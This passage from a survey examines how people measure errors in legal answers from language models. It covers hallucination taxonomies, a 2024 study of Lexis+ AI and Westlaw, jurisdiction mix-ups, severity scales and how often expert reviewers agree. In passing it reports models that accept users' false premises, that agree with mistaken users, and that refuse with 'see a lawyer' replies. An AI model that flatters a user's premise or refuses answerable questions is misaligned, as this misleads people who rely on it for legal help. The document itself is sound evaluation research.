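| Omitted condition or deadline | The model leaves out the four-year limit for sales of goods | Search for exceptions, or use a reference answer that lists them |
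| Facts added to the question | The model relies on a letter admitting the breach, which the user never mentioned | Trace every fact in the answer back to the question |
| Accepted false premise | The user asks why New York allows ten years, and the model explains why | Check the assumptions in the question before reading the answer |
| Incomplete answer or refusal | The model says that time limits vary and suggests seeing a lawyer | List what the user asked and mark what the answer leaves out |
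| Overconfidence about unsettled law | The model presents one court's view as settled when other courts disagree | Search for contrary decisions |

Some of these errors come from how the model handles the question. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, includes invented exhibits, admissions and letters from earlier lawyers among its error types. A model can state the law correctly and still mislead a client by relying on an invented admission.

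The legal experts in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) also criticised chatbots for accepting the user's view of the problem. One expert explained that a homeowner facing a foreclosure sale needs someone to ask about their finances and whether they qualify for an alternative. Delaying the sale might also give them time to sell the house for more. A chatbot that answers only the question about the sale may say nothing false, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements would pass the answer.

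### Correctness first, then groundedness

Magesh and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) reduced most of these classes to the final labels "accurate", "incomplete" and "hallucinated". Their reviewers graded correctness first. A false statement made an answer incorrect even if the statement was irrelevant to the question, and an irrelevant answer counted as a refusal.

The reviewers then graded groundedness, but only for correct answers. If one statement had no citation and another had a citation that did not support it, the answer received the more serious label, misgrounded. The two grades determined the final label:

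| Correctness | Groundedness | Final label | New York example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate | Six years, citing section 213 |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete | Six years, citing nothing |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated | Six years, citing section 214 |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated | Ten years, whatever the citation |
| Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete | "I cannot answer that question" |

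Reviewers count an ungrounded answer as incomplete because it makes no false claim about a source. They did not grade the citations in incorrect answers, so the scheme gives no total for bad citations. For example, an answer that gives a wrong deadline and cites an irrelevant case counts as one hallucination, the same as an answer with only the wrong deadline.

A special rule applied to false premises. If a user asked for a case that did not exist, a reply that the tool could not find any information counted as correct, while a reply that it could not provide any counted as a refusal. The replies are almost identical, but only the first suggests that the case may not exist.

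#### Questions and results

Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, including bar exam questions and legal doctrines, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained false premises. One of these requested a case establishing that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

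The results are dated. Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May. LexisNexis released a new version soon after its tool was tested. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the results appear to concern older versions of the products.

| Tool in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
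|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why incomplete answers need their own label. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had almost the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions. Of its answers that were labelled either accurate or hallucinated, almost half were hallucinated.

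Many of the errors involved real sources. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Because the case is real and concerns the right subject, only a reviewer who read the decision would find the mistake.

Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, that allowed police to search a car for a driver's documents. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* In another answer, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. A reviewer could find the bankruptcy error by looking up the rule, but finding the California error required knowing how *Lopez* had treated *Arturo D.*

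Whether an answer is wrong can depend on when it is reviewed. Ask Practical Law AI produced an answer that the law in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The reviewers counted this as a hallucination because the circuit's court of appeals had struck down a federal ban in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so a reviewer today might mark the same answer correct.

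Models can also apply a new law to a case that an older law governs. For example, an Ohio contract claim that arose in 2015 falls under the old eight-year filing limit, so an answer based on the current six-year limit is wrong. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) separately counts answers that apply a civil code to a case governed by earlier law and answers that make the reverse error.

### Knowing a place's law and applying another's

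Models may also know the law of some places better than others. To measure this, *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) rewrote requests for legal advice on Reddit as 100 short scenarios, removing any sign of where they happened. There were 25 scenarios each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. The researchers then set each scenario in all three of Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

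The researchers tested three models from late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. They ran every prompt ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 outputs to grade.

Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, found the cited provisions online and compared them with the summaries. They labelled a summary accurate if it matched the provision in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it matched in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. They used a fourth label when the reply was that no written law applied. Leaving out these "no law" replies, the lawyers' agreement on the 201 outputs they both labelled was 0.66, measured by Cohen's kappa.

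| City | Accurate | Minor | Major | No law | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% | 24% |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% | 46% |

Error rates also varied widely within a city. In the Sydney scenarios, the models made errors in 39 percent of the 33 outputs that cited Australia's federal employment law and in all 32 that cited the state's residential tenancy law. Curran and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions, though they could not check the training data.

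The "no law" replies distort the comparison between models. Gemini gave 75 of the 86, while the other two models found a law for nearly all the same scenarios. The researchers did not count these replies as errors, so Gemini's error rate of 53 percent looks slightly better than Claude's 56 percent. When those replies are excluded, Gemini's rate rises to 71 percent and Claude's stays at 56 percent.

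Whether an error is minor or major depends on how well the summary matches the cited provision, which may have little to do with the advice itself. In one Los Angeles scenario, a model correctly stated that a landlord has 21 days to return a tenant's deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). The lawyers called this error minor. The rule had been in (g)(1) for years before an amendment moved it, so the model was probably repeating an old reference.

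In a Sydney scenario, a defendant was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. A model correctly answered that the court could issue an arrest warrant, but cited a section about challenging the revocation of parole. The lawyers called this a major hallucination.

*Place Matters* measures how accurately models describe each city's law, but not how often they apply the law of another place. An invented Sydney tenancy rule and a California rule applied to a Sydney tenant would both receive the label "major".

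#### Counting answers from another jurisdiction

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) directly counted uses of another state's law by asking questions with numerical answers. The 153 questions covered three income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Feng asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each question twice, without search tools, and looked for wrong answers that matched another state's current limit both times.

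A wrong number can match another state's limit by coincidence. Claude gave 41 percent of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That is Iowa's current figure, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Counting every match with another state gave 47 cases for GPT and 37 for Claude. After Feng removed answers that matched the correct state's earlier figures or another way of stating its limit, 25 and 10 remained. Removing answers that matched any number in the correct state's rows of the official data book left 15 and 8.

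Reviewers cannot tell from a wrong legal answer alone where the model got it. If a model gives eight years as the time limit for a new Ohio contract claim, a reviewer should check Ohio's old statutes before concluding that the model used another state's law. A match does not prove where the model got the number. If the model gives six years for Illinois, it could have taken that figure from New York, from any other state with the same limit, or from no specific source.

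Other work counts jurisdiction errors less directly. *CrossLex* (2026) covers 55 legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany, and includes wrong answer options that confuse jurisdictions or swap their rules. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, 4 percent of the errors that a model judge flagged concerned a cited document's jurisdiction. The published shares are multiples of 4 percent, so this may have been one error in a sample of 25.

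A model may also assume a jurisdiction when the user has not named one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator labelled the country assumed in each of 2,520 responses. A second person relabelled 150 of them, and agreement between the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.78.

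With no added instructions, US developers' models used a US framework in 29 percent of their English responses, and Chinese developers' models did so in 16 percent. When the models were instructed to give a single answer, the combined figure rose to 74.5 percent. The prompt did not specify a country, so these responses are not necessarily legal errors. But a reviewer in Boston might pass an answer that a reviewer in London would fail, unless their guide specifies whether the model should have asked which country's law applied.

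### Nine categories for explanations of Vietnamese law

Omissions and bad examples matter more when a model has the law in front of it and only has to explain it. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (April 2026), Le gave 60 articles of Vietnamese criminal, civil and land law to four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1). Each model explained every article to a layperson and added a practical example, twice, producing 480 outputs.

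Five law students graded the outputs using nine categories that Le had developed with legal experts:

| Category | Meaning | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of core elements | Leaves out a main condition, right or duty | 80 |
| Omission of exceptions | Leaves out an exception or limitation | 85 |
| Hallucination | Invents information or legal consequences | 71 |
| Misinterpretation | Explains a legal term incorrectly | 98 |
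| Oversimplification | Loses an essential legal distinction | 73 |
| Cross-reference failure | Ignores relevant content in another article | 0 |
| Internal contradiction | Contradicts itself | 20 |
| Irrelevant example | Gives an example that does not fit the article | 57 |
| Incorrect example | Gives a relevant example with the wrong legal result | 110 |

The students found 594 errors, 28 percent of them in the examples. Two students marked each output separately, with a kappa of 0.72, and then resolved their disagreements in a group session. Le does not explain how the kappa handled outputs with several errors. Le acknowledges that practising lawyers might have noticed mistakes the students missed.

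It is surprising that the students found no cross-reference failures, because Le chose the articles for their complexity. A student would have to open the cross-referenced article to see what the model had ignored, and the students may rarely have done so. It may also be that few of the articles depended on others.

The same students scored each output's accuracy from 1 to 5, and a higher score didn't always mean fewer errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score, 4.71, but also the most errors, 196 in 120 outputs. Grok-1 scored 4.39 with 89 errors. Le argues that Claude's high score came from the simpler parts of the articles and masked its failures on the harder parts.

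This may be part of the explanation, but 70 percent of the accuracy score was for preserving the core rule and including all its conditions. The students found no omitted core elements, misinterpretations or oversimplifications in Grok-1's outputs, so Grok-1 should have scored especially well on those criteria. Evidently, the students' general impression of an output can't replace a list of its errors.

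### Why one mistake can fit several classes

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model says yes and cites the federal appeal rule that sets a 30-day deadline. The rule is real, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

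This mistake fits at least four rows of the table of error classes, because the model applied the wrong rule, cited an authority that does not support its advice, left out an exception and accepted the user's false premise. Two reviewers might recognise the same mistake but assign it to different classes, which would lower their agreement on error types even if they agreed about the law.

Taranukhin and Shwartz avoid part of this problem by recording several features of each important claim, such as whether its source exists, applies to the facts and supports the statement. These features then determine the class of error. Taranukhin and Shwartz also recommend reporting agreement separately for each feature, because reviewers will probably agree more often on whether a source exists than on whether it supports an inference.

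How an error is classified also depends on the scheme. Suppose the company in the New York example had sold a machine, and the model again gave six years without mentioning the shorter limit for goods. Le's students could mark this as an omitted exception or an oversimplification. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, worked with licensed lawyers on a scheme of 27 subclasses. Their scheme could class the same answer as an "exception omission" or a "period error", meaning a wrong deadline. Two studies could therefore report different numbers of omissions for identical answers.

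Magesh and colleagues separately classified hallucinations by cause, comparing answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. They linked 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations to poor retrieval, 38 percent to inapplicable authority, 28 percent to faulty reasoning and 6 percent to agreeing with a mistaken user. These shares total more than 100 percent because one answer can have several causes. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61 percent of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool. Better search might therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often misread useful documents it had retrieved.

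### Several errors in one answer

An answer can also contain several unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong deadline, an invented case and a missing exception. If reviewers report only the share of answers with at least one error, an answer with all three counts the same as an answer with one. If they report the total number of errors, a few very bad answers can make a model look worse than it usually is. Le reports 594 errors, an average of 1.24 per output, but readers cannot tell from this average how many outputs had none.

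Zhou and colleagues report both kinds of measure for AI agents working on Chinese law. "Hallucination frequency" is the share of attempts with at least one error. "Hallucination density" is the share of applicable error types that occurred in an attempt, averaged over all attempts. If three of ten applicable error types occurred in an attempt, its density is 30 percent.

In the tests, between 88 and 94 percent of attempts contained at least one error about the law, while the error density was only 26 to 36 percent. The frequency was so high for every system that it did little to distinguish them. A model judge graded the attempts, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these figures do not estimate error rates in ordinary use.

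When a question has a known number of parts, reviewers can give partial credit. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, a case that requires three laws contributes a third of an error for each law the model misses. This keeps complicated cases from dominating the total, but missing the only relevant law in one case then counts as much as missing all three in another.

How much extra length raises the risk of an error depends on the error rate per statement. If each statement has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* statements contains at least one error with probability

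1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, 18 percent of ten-statement answers contain at least one error, compared with 28 percent of sixteen-statement answers. The longer answers look less reliable, although each statement in them is just as likely to be right.

This formula can estimate how much length affected the 2024 results. Westlaw's answers were on average 1.6 times as long as Lexis+ AI's. If both tools had made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 17 percent would imply about 26 percent for Westlaw. The actual figure was 33 percent, so length could explain a little over half the gap. The estimate is crude because the average lengths exclude refusals and an answer with one error often has others.

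A model can avoid false statements by leaving out exceptions, so a short answer is not necessarily safer. A study that counts false statements should also count omissions, or its results will favor models that write less.

### Why severity needs its own scale

Error classes are a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. Under Magesh and colleagues' guide, a case citation with the year off by one is incorrect and therefore a hallucination, and so is an answer that reverses a Supreme Court holding. A lawyer would probably find the case despite the wrong year, but could lose an argument by relying on the reversed holding.

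Stanford Law School's Legal Design Lab recommends separating errors from their consequences, as medical safety researchers do. A nurse may record the wrong dose without the patient receiving it. Similarly, a model may cite an invented case that a lawyer deletes before filing, which still counts as a model error even though it harms nobody.

A person without a lawyer is less likely to catch a mistake in a legal answer. In a study described by Stanford Law School, experts considered partly true answers more dangerous than completely wrong ones, because users tend to trust an answer that sounds authoritative. Errors about procedure, such as filing steps and deadlines, were among the most harmful. An answer that is right except for one date may therefore deserve a worse severity grade than one that is obviously nonsense.

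Taranukhin and Shwartz propose three levels of risk. Low-risk claims are background statements that are unlikely to affect what the user does. Medium-risk claims may affect planning or preparing documents. High-risk claims concern matters such as deadlines, eligibility, custody, detention and immigration status. Reviewers can assign these levels before they know whether a claim is right, so their opinion of the answer doesn't influence their view of the risk.

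Even among high-risk errors, the consequences can depend on the direction of the error. Telling someone they have 30 days to appeal when they have 60 may only make them hurry, although someone who asks on day 40 may give up a valid appeal. Telling someone they have 60 days when they have 30 could make them miss the deadline even if they ask on the first day. Both answers give the wrong deadline and have the same risk level, so a reviewer would also have to record the likely consequence to distinguish them.

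An average error on a numerical severity scale can hide such differences. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models recognise how a later court treated an earlier case, on a scale from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for a case that is no longer valid. The best average error on the broader set of categories was 0.39 points. A model could get that average by being off by one point in 39 percent of cases, or by mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral citation, a four-point error, in about 10 percent. Lawyers would much prefer the one-point errors, so a study should also report how many errors of each size the model made.

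Reviewers also cannot infer severity from the overall error rate. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded answers from 21 open models to 10,000 general questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Differences in error rates left unexplained 64.5 percent of the variation in a measure of how common severe errors were. The questions covered eight subject areas, so the exact figure may not apply to legal answers, but the result is still a reason to grade severity directly, even when two legal tools make the same number of mistakes.

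## How often do expert reviewers agree?

Two legally trained people who separately judge whether a model's answer is right usually agree about five times in six. When they judge which of two arguments is stronger, they agree only slightly more often than the half expected by chance. Other figures fall between these two, depending on what the reviewers grade, what they can check it against and how the researchers calculate agreement.

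### Checking an answer against the law

In one of the more demanding checks, Magesh and colleagues had a fourth grader regrade 48 answers using only the written criteria. Each answer had one earlier grade because the first three graders had divided the work. The sample covered every tool and question type, with a few extra questions on citation format because that subject is especially technical.

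The fourth grader gave the same final label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) to 41 of the 48 answers, or 85.4 percent, and Cohen's kappa was 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on a little over a third of the answers, about the rate expected if the three labels were equally common. The high agreement therefore doesn't come from most answers getting a passing grade, as it may have in the two studies with skewed grades.

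If all seven splits were between "hallucinated" and another label, and the fourth grader was always the stricter one, the two sets of grades would give hallucination rates almost 15 points apart, which is nearly the whole gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool. Splits in both directions would mostly cancel out. Graders can also agree that an answer is hallucinated but disagree about why, because the label covers both false answers and true but misgrounded ones.

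A court judgment can largely serve as a reference answer. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) introduced LEGIT, a data set of civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts, in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They used a language model to turn each judgment into a tree of issues, and corrected the 300 trees in the test set by hand. Each tree has the claim and the court's order at the top and, below them, the arguments on which the order depended, each with the court's conclusion. In a dispute over accident insurance, for example, the order may depend on whether a death was an insured accident, which in turn depends on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. Lee and colleagues left out cases where the judge has discretion over the result, such as the amount awarded for pain and suffering.

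Twelve models received the facts and the claim, and had to predict the court's order and explain their reasoning. Seven licensed Korean lawyers then graded responses to 44 cases with 300 issues in total. Two groups of these lawyers graded the same responses without communicating with each other. For each issue, a lawyer entered two scores of 1 or 0, one for whether the response raised the issue and one for whether it reached the court's conclusion. A written guide required the lawyers to accept any legally equivalent argument as raising an issue, but to mark a conclusion wrong if it differed from the court's on a sum of money or the date interest began to run.

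The lawyers spent 12.78 hours on this in total, or about 77 seconds per issue in each group. A grader who already has the court's conclusion has little legal research left to do.

Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was 0.87, above the 0.8 that Krippendorff recommends. But this figure is for each response's total score, and the groups may have agreed less on the individual marks. A response earns 5 of its 10 points for predicting the right order, up to 2 for raising the issues and up to 3 for resolving them correctly. Lawyers can easily see whether the predicted order matches the real one, and agreement on that alone can raise alpha considerably.

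Suppose that half the responses predict the right order and both groups always recognise them. Suppose also that the points for issues have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the groups agree on those points no better than chance. The order then contributes a variance of 5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 and the issues contribute 1.5² = 2.25, so that

α = 1 − (2 × 2.25) / (2 × (6.25 + 2.25)) = 0.74

The lawyers would clear Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 even if their grading of the issues were worthless. On the same assumptions, an overall alpha of 0.87 would require an alpha of only about 0.51 for the issue points. The assumptions are invented, so 0.51 is not an estimate of how well the Korean lawyers agreed on issues, but it shows how much agreement on total scores can overstate agreement on the marks that make them up.

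For the Vals AI test *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising US attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Three of the attorneys separately graded 45 model answers, which involved 341 criteria, to test how consistently attorneys apply the rubrics. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 percent of the criteria (kappa 0.644) and on the overall pass-or-fail result for 87.9 percent of the answers (kappa 0.735).

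The attorneys agreed more often on whole answers than on the criteria that decide them. This can happen because one missed criterion is enough to fail an answer. If one attorney fails an answer for omitting a statute and another fails it for omitting an exception, they disagree on two criteria but agree that the answer fails.

Drozdov and colleagues kept only questions with an answer objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and at least one other attorney reviewed each question. Although these conditions favoured agreement, two attorneys still disagreed on one criterion in six.

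### Judging and counting arguments

Agreement was far lower in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which asked people to assess advocacy. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The researchers chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented because they wanted hard questions.

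Two law graduates read the same 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs (55.6 percent), with a kappa of 0.116. If both had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of agreeing at least that often.

The two graduates agreed more in how often they chose each model overall than in their choices on individual pairs. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments to the other models', choosing them in 65.6 and 58.9 percent of the pairs that included one. But they differed on Gemini 3 Pro, whose arguments one graduate chose in 33.3 percent of comparisons and the other in 47.8 percent.

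Suttle and Lillis also had two research assistants read 50 of the model-written submissions and classify the first, last and main argument in each. An argument could rely on the text of the law, its purpose, precedent, or how a rule fits the wider legal system. Kappa was 0.48 for the first argument, 0.49 for the last and 0.42 for the main one.

The assistants also counted the arguments in each submission, meaning the freestanding points that directly supported its position. Their counts matched for only one of the 50 submissions. One assistant divided the submissions more coarsely and consistently counted fewer arguments. For example, an advocate might argue that the ordinary meaning of "company" excludes a trade association, and that a neighbouring section uses the word in the same sense. Readers may differ on whether this is one argument about the text or two.

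The counts may still be useful even though they matched in only one submission out of 50. If one assistant always found two fewer arguments than the other, their counts would never match, but they would rank the submissions in the same order. The difference is more serious when a count becomes the denominator of an error rate. If two reviewers find the same two errors in an answer, but one divides the answer into five points and the other into ten, they will report error rates of 40 percent and 20 percent.

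### The studies side by side

Two more studies asked legal experts to grade answers to exam questions. For *LEXam* (2025), a test built from Swiss law exams, three experts with Swiss law degrees scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners graded 15 essays by people and models.

The table compares these studies with others that report agreement between people grading model-written legal work. In the "Agreement" column, a percentage is the share of identical grades, κ is kappa, α is Krippendorff's alpha and *r* is a correlation.

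| Study | Who graded | What they graded | What they could check it against | Number double-graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Seven licensed lawyers in two groups | Predicted court judgments | The court's conclusion on each issue | 44 responses, 300 issues | α 0.87 for total scores |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three graders, then a fourth | Research answers | Written criteria and legal sources | 48 | 85.4%, κ 0.77 |
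| Drozdov and colleagues | Three practising attorneys | Research answers | Yes-or-no rubric | 45 answers, 341 criteria | Criteria: 83.4%, κ 0.64; answers: 87.9%, κ 0.74 |
| Le | Law students in pairs | Explanations of Vietnamese law | The article explained | 480 | κ 0.72 |
| Curran and colleagues | Two of the authors, both lawyers | Summaries of legal provisions | The cited provision | 216, of which 201 count towards κ | κ 0.66 |
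| Enguehard and colleagues | Two legal experts | Answers about contracts | The contract | 150 | Correctness 77–88%; relevance 53–54% |
| Piccioli and colleagues | Two tax lawyers | Issues extracted from judgments | The judgment | 28 | 64–100%, AC2 0.93–1.00 |
| Xu and colleagues | A law student and a researcher with a law doctorate | Statements of legal rules | The source paragraph | 100 | AC1 0.96 |
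| *LEXam* | Three legal experts | Exam answers | A professor's answer exists for each question | 50 | Weighted κ 0.49, *r* 0.70 |
| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | Three examiners | Bar exam essays | A grading regulation | 15 | α 0.36 |
| Yang and colleagues, rubrics | Practising lawyers | Work such as memos and clauses | Point rubric | 206 overlaps | 0.44 |
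| Yang and colleagues, pairs | Practising lawyers | Pairs of documents | Nothing | 1,530 judgments, grouped by task | 55.3%, α 0.13 |
| Suttle and Lillis, types | Two research assistants | Types of argument | Definitions | 50 | κ 0.42–0.49 |
| Suttle and Lillis, pairs | Two law graduates | Pairs of arguments | Nothing | 180 | 55.6%, κ 0.12 |
| Suttle and Lillis, counts | Two research assistants | Number of arguments | A definition | 50 | 2% |

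### Does a reference answer produce agreement?

In the table, reviewers seem to agree more when they can check a grade against a text or a reference answer, and less when they judge relevance or persuasiveness or decide how to divide an answer. But the studies differ in many other ways, so comparisons within a single study are a better test.

Several of these comparisons suggest that experts agree more when they have something definite to check an answer against. The two Italian tax lawyers agreed much more on how many citations the model had explained faithfully, which they could check in the judgment, than on whether it had stated the issue at the right level of generality. Enguehard and colleagues' experts agreed more often on correctness than on relevance, although part of that gap may be chance agreement, because most of the answers were correct. The Thai examiners' alpha rises from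 0.36 to 0.73 when three answers on a point that the grading regulation doesn't cover are excluded.

Reviewers who have a rubric for each question don't always agree more. Drozdov and colleagues' attorneys had one, but their kappa was lower than that of Magesh's graders, who used general criteria. The practising lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study also had a rubric for each task, and their agreement was only 0.44.

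Agreement may differ because some rubrics leave more to the reviewer's judgment. A Korean lawyer comparing a predicted payment with the court's order has almost nothing to decide. The rubrics that Yang and colleagues used award points for structure and style as well as substance, and deduct points for irrelevant material. Two lawyers who read such a rubric carefully can still disagree about whether a paragraph on background law is irrelevant.

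Graders may need little legal knowledge if they have a thorough reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded with the official answers and relevant legal documents in front of them and reached a kappa of 0.88. The paper considers specialised legal expertise unnecessary for such grading. This kind of high agreement is good evidence that the graders can compare two texts, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a mistake in the official answer.

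*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how people and models grade open-text legal answers and lists more studies in which experts had rubrics or reference answers. Annotators of Greek bar exam answers reached an alpha of 0.74. On Chinese practice tasks, each expert's scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the experts' average. Attorneys' scores on Korean bar exam questions correlated at 0.93, but that figure covers only the easy items.

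These results suggest that reviewers agree when the reference answer settles the point they are grading. A reference answer helps much less when reviewers still have to weigh omissions, style or relevance. Legal training and experience have no obvious effect across the table. Vietnamese law students reached a higher kappa than practising US attorneys, though on a different task.

### Agreement on human legal work

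Lawyers also disagree when they grade work written by people. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 law professors in the United States all marked one set of essays, with no guide to scoring. The grades of any one professor had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.58, which means that 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays and the rest came from the professors or from chance. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

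*BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning that Nagl co-wrote, produced similar figures more than half a century later. Three reviewers graded 45 case solutions, 30 by people and 15 by models, without seeing each other's grades. Reliability was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. On a typical solution, the highest and lowest scores were 23.9 raw points apart. Elsewhere in the study, an error of 10.8 raw points corresponds to 2.7 points on the German 0-to-18 grading scale. At that ratio, the highest and lowest scores were about six grade points apart.

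Graders can disagree widely even when they have a reference answer. In a 2024 study of German mock exams, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 beginners' scripts with a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, again on the scale from 0 to 18, which is enough to separate a fail from a comfortable pass.

The range exaggerates how far two graders usually differ, because it depends on the two most extreme of 15 or 16 people. If the grades followed a bell curve, two graders chosen at random would differ by about 2 points on average. The three LEXam experts differed by 1.95 points on average, on a scale of only 0 to 10.

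Another German study compared two groups of graders on a mock exam in public law. The spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. This is stronger evidence for the narrower pattern than any comparison across the table, because both groups marked the same exam. A model solution states the law, while a point scheme also gives the value of each part. But Nagl cites a British project from 2004 in which law graders who shared written criteria still marked inconsistently unless they also met to compare their marking.

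Examiners whose grades decide careers therefore add other safeguards. They have graders practise on the same scripts, and they mix in scripts with known scores to identify graders who have become stricter or more lenient. Nagl notes that the new US bar exam, NextGen, uses independent double grading and adjudication for written answers.

Professors reading human essays had a reliability of 0.58, which is not obviously better or worse than the figures for lawyers reading model answers. Much of the disagreement in studies of language models is probably ordinary disagreement among legal graders, which better models would not remove.

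### Why the figures are not directly comparable

The values in the table's last column can't be used to rank the studies by reliability, even among studies that use the same kind of coefficient.

Measured agreement among the LEXam experts depends on the coefficient used. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49. Correlation ignores differences in strictness. If one expert always gave exactly three points less than another, their correlation would be 1, but their weighted kappa would be below 1 because their scores would never match. *LEXam* calls the 0.49 "substantial" agreement, although it is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

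Agreement figures also depend on whether researchers compare reviewers with one another or with the group as a whole. In *Legal Research Bench*, 83.4 percent agreement between pairs of attorneys implies that all three agreed on 256 of the 341 criteria and split two to one on the other 85. Comparing each attorney with the majority instead gives (3 × 256 + 2 × 85) / (3 × 341), or 91.7 percent. This figure is higher because each attorney's own vote helps decide the majority. Drozdov and colleagues describe the 83.4 percent both as agreement with the majority and as agreement between pairs, but only the second description fits their kappa of 0.644. The Chinese correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 are raised in a similar way if each expert's own scores count towards the average.

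#### The range of quality

Reliability also depends on how much the answers differ from each other. In its simplest form, the intraclass correlation is

reliability = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance in quality between answers and E is the variance due to graders. Suppose that the grader variance is 1. If the answers' quality has a variance of 4, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If its variance is only 1, the same graders making the same errors have a reliability of 0.50.

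This could explain part of the gap between the Korean lawyers and those in Yang and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues drew responses from 12 models, from OpenAI's o3 to a small open model with 4 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used a single strong model for every document, and its "excellent" and "intermediate" work often earned similar rubric scores, so even small disagreements between lawyers would be large compared with the differences between documents.

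#### Who the graders are and how they prepare

In both *Place Matters* and *Beyond Case Law*, the two graders were also authors of the paper. People who design a study together have usually discussed many borderline cases, and they may not have written down everything they decided, so an outsider with only the written guide might not reach the same level of agreement. Magesh's fourth grader and the seven Korean lawyers provide a better test of whether someone else could apply the scheme.

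Preparation also affects how often reviewers agree. The Italian tax lawyers trained together before the test, while the LEXam experts received only brief instructions. Training is good practice, but agreement between two lawyers who trained together is weak evidence that a third would give the same grade. Seeing another reviewer's grade is a bigger problem because, according to Nagl, graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. Agreement therefore means very little if the second reviewer can see the first one's marks.

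#### Selective reporting

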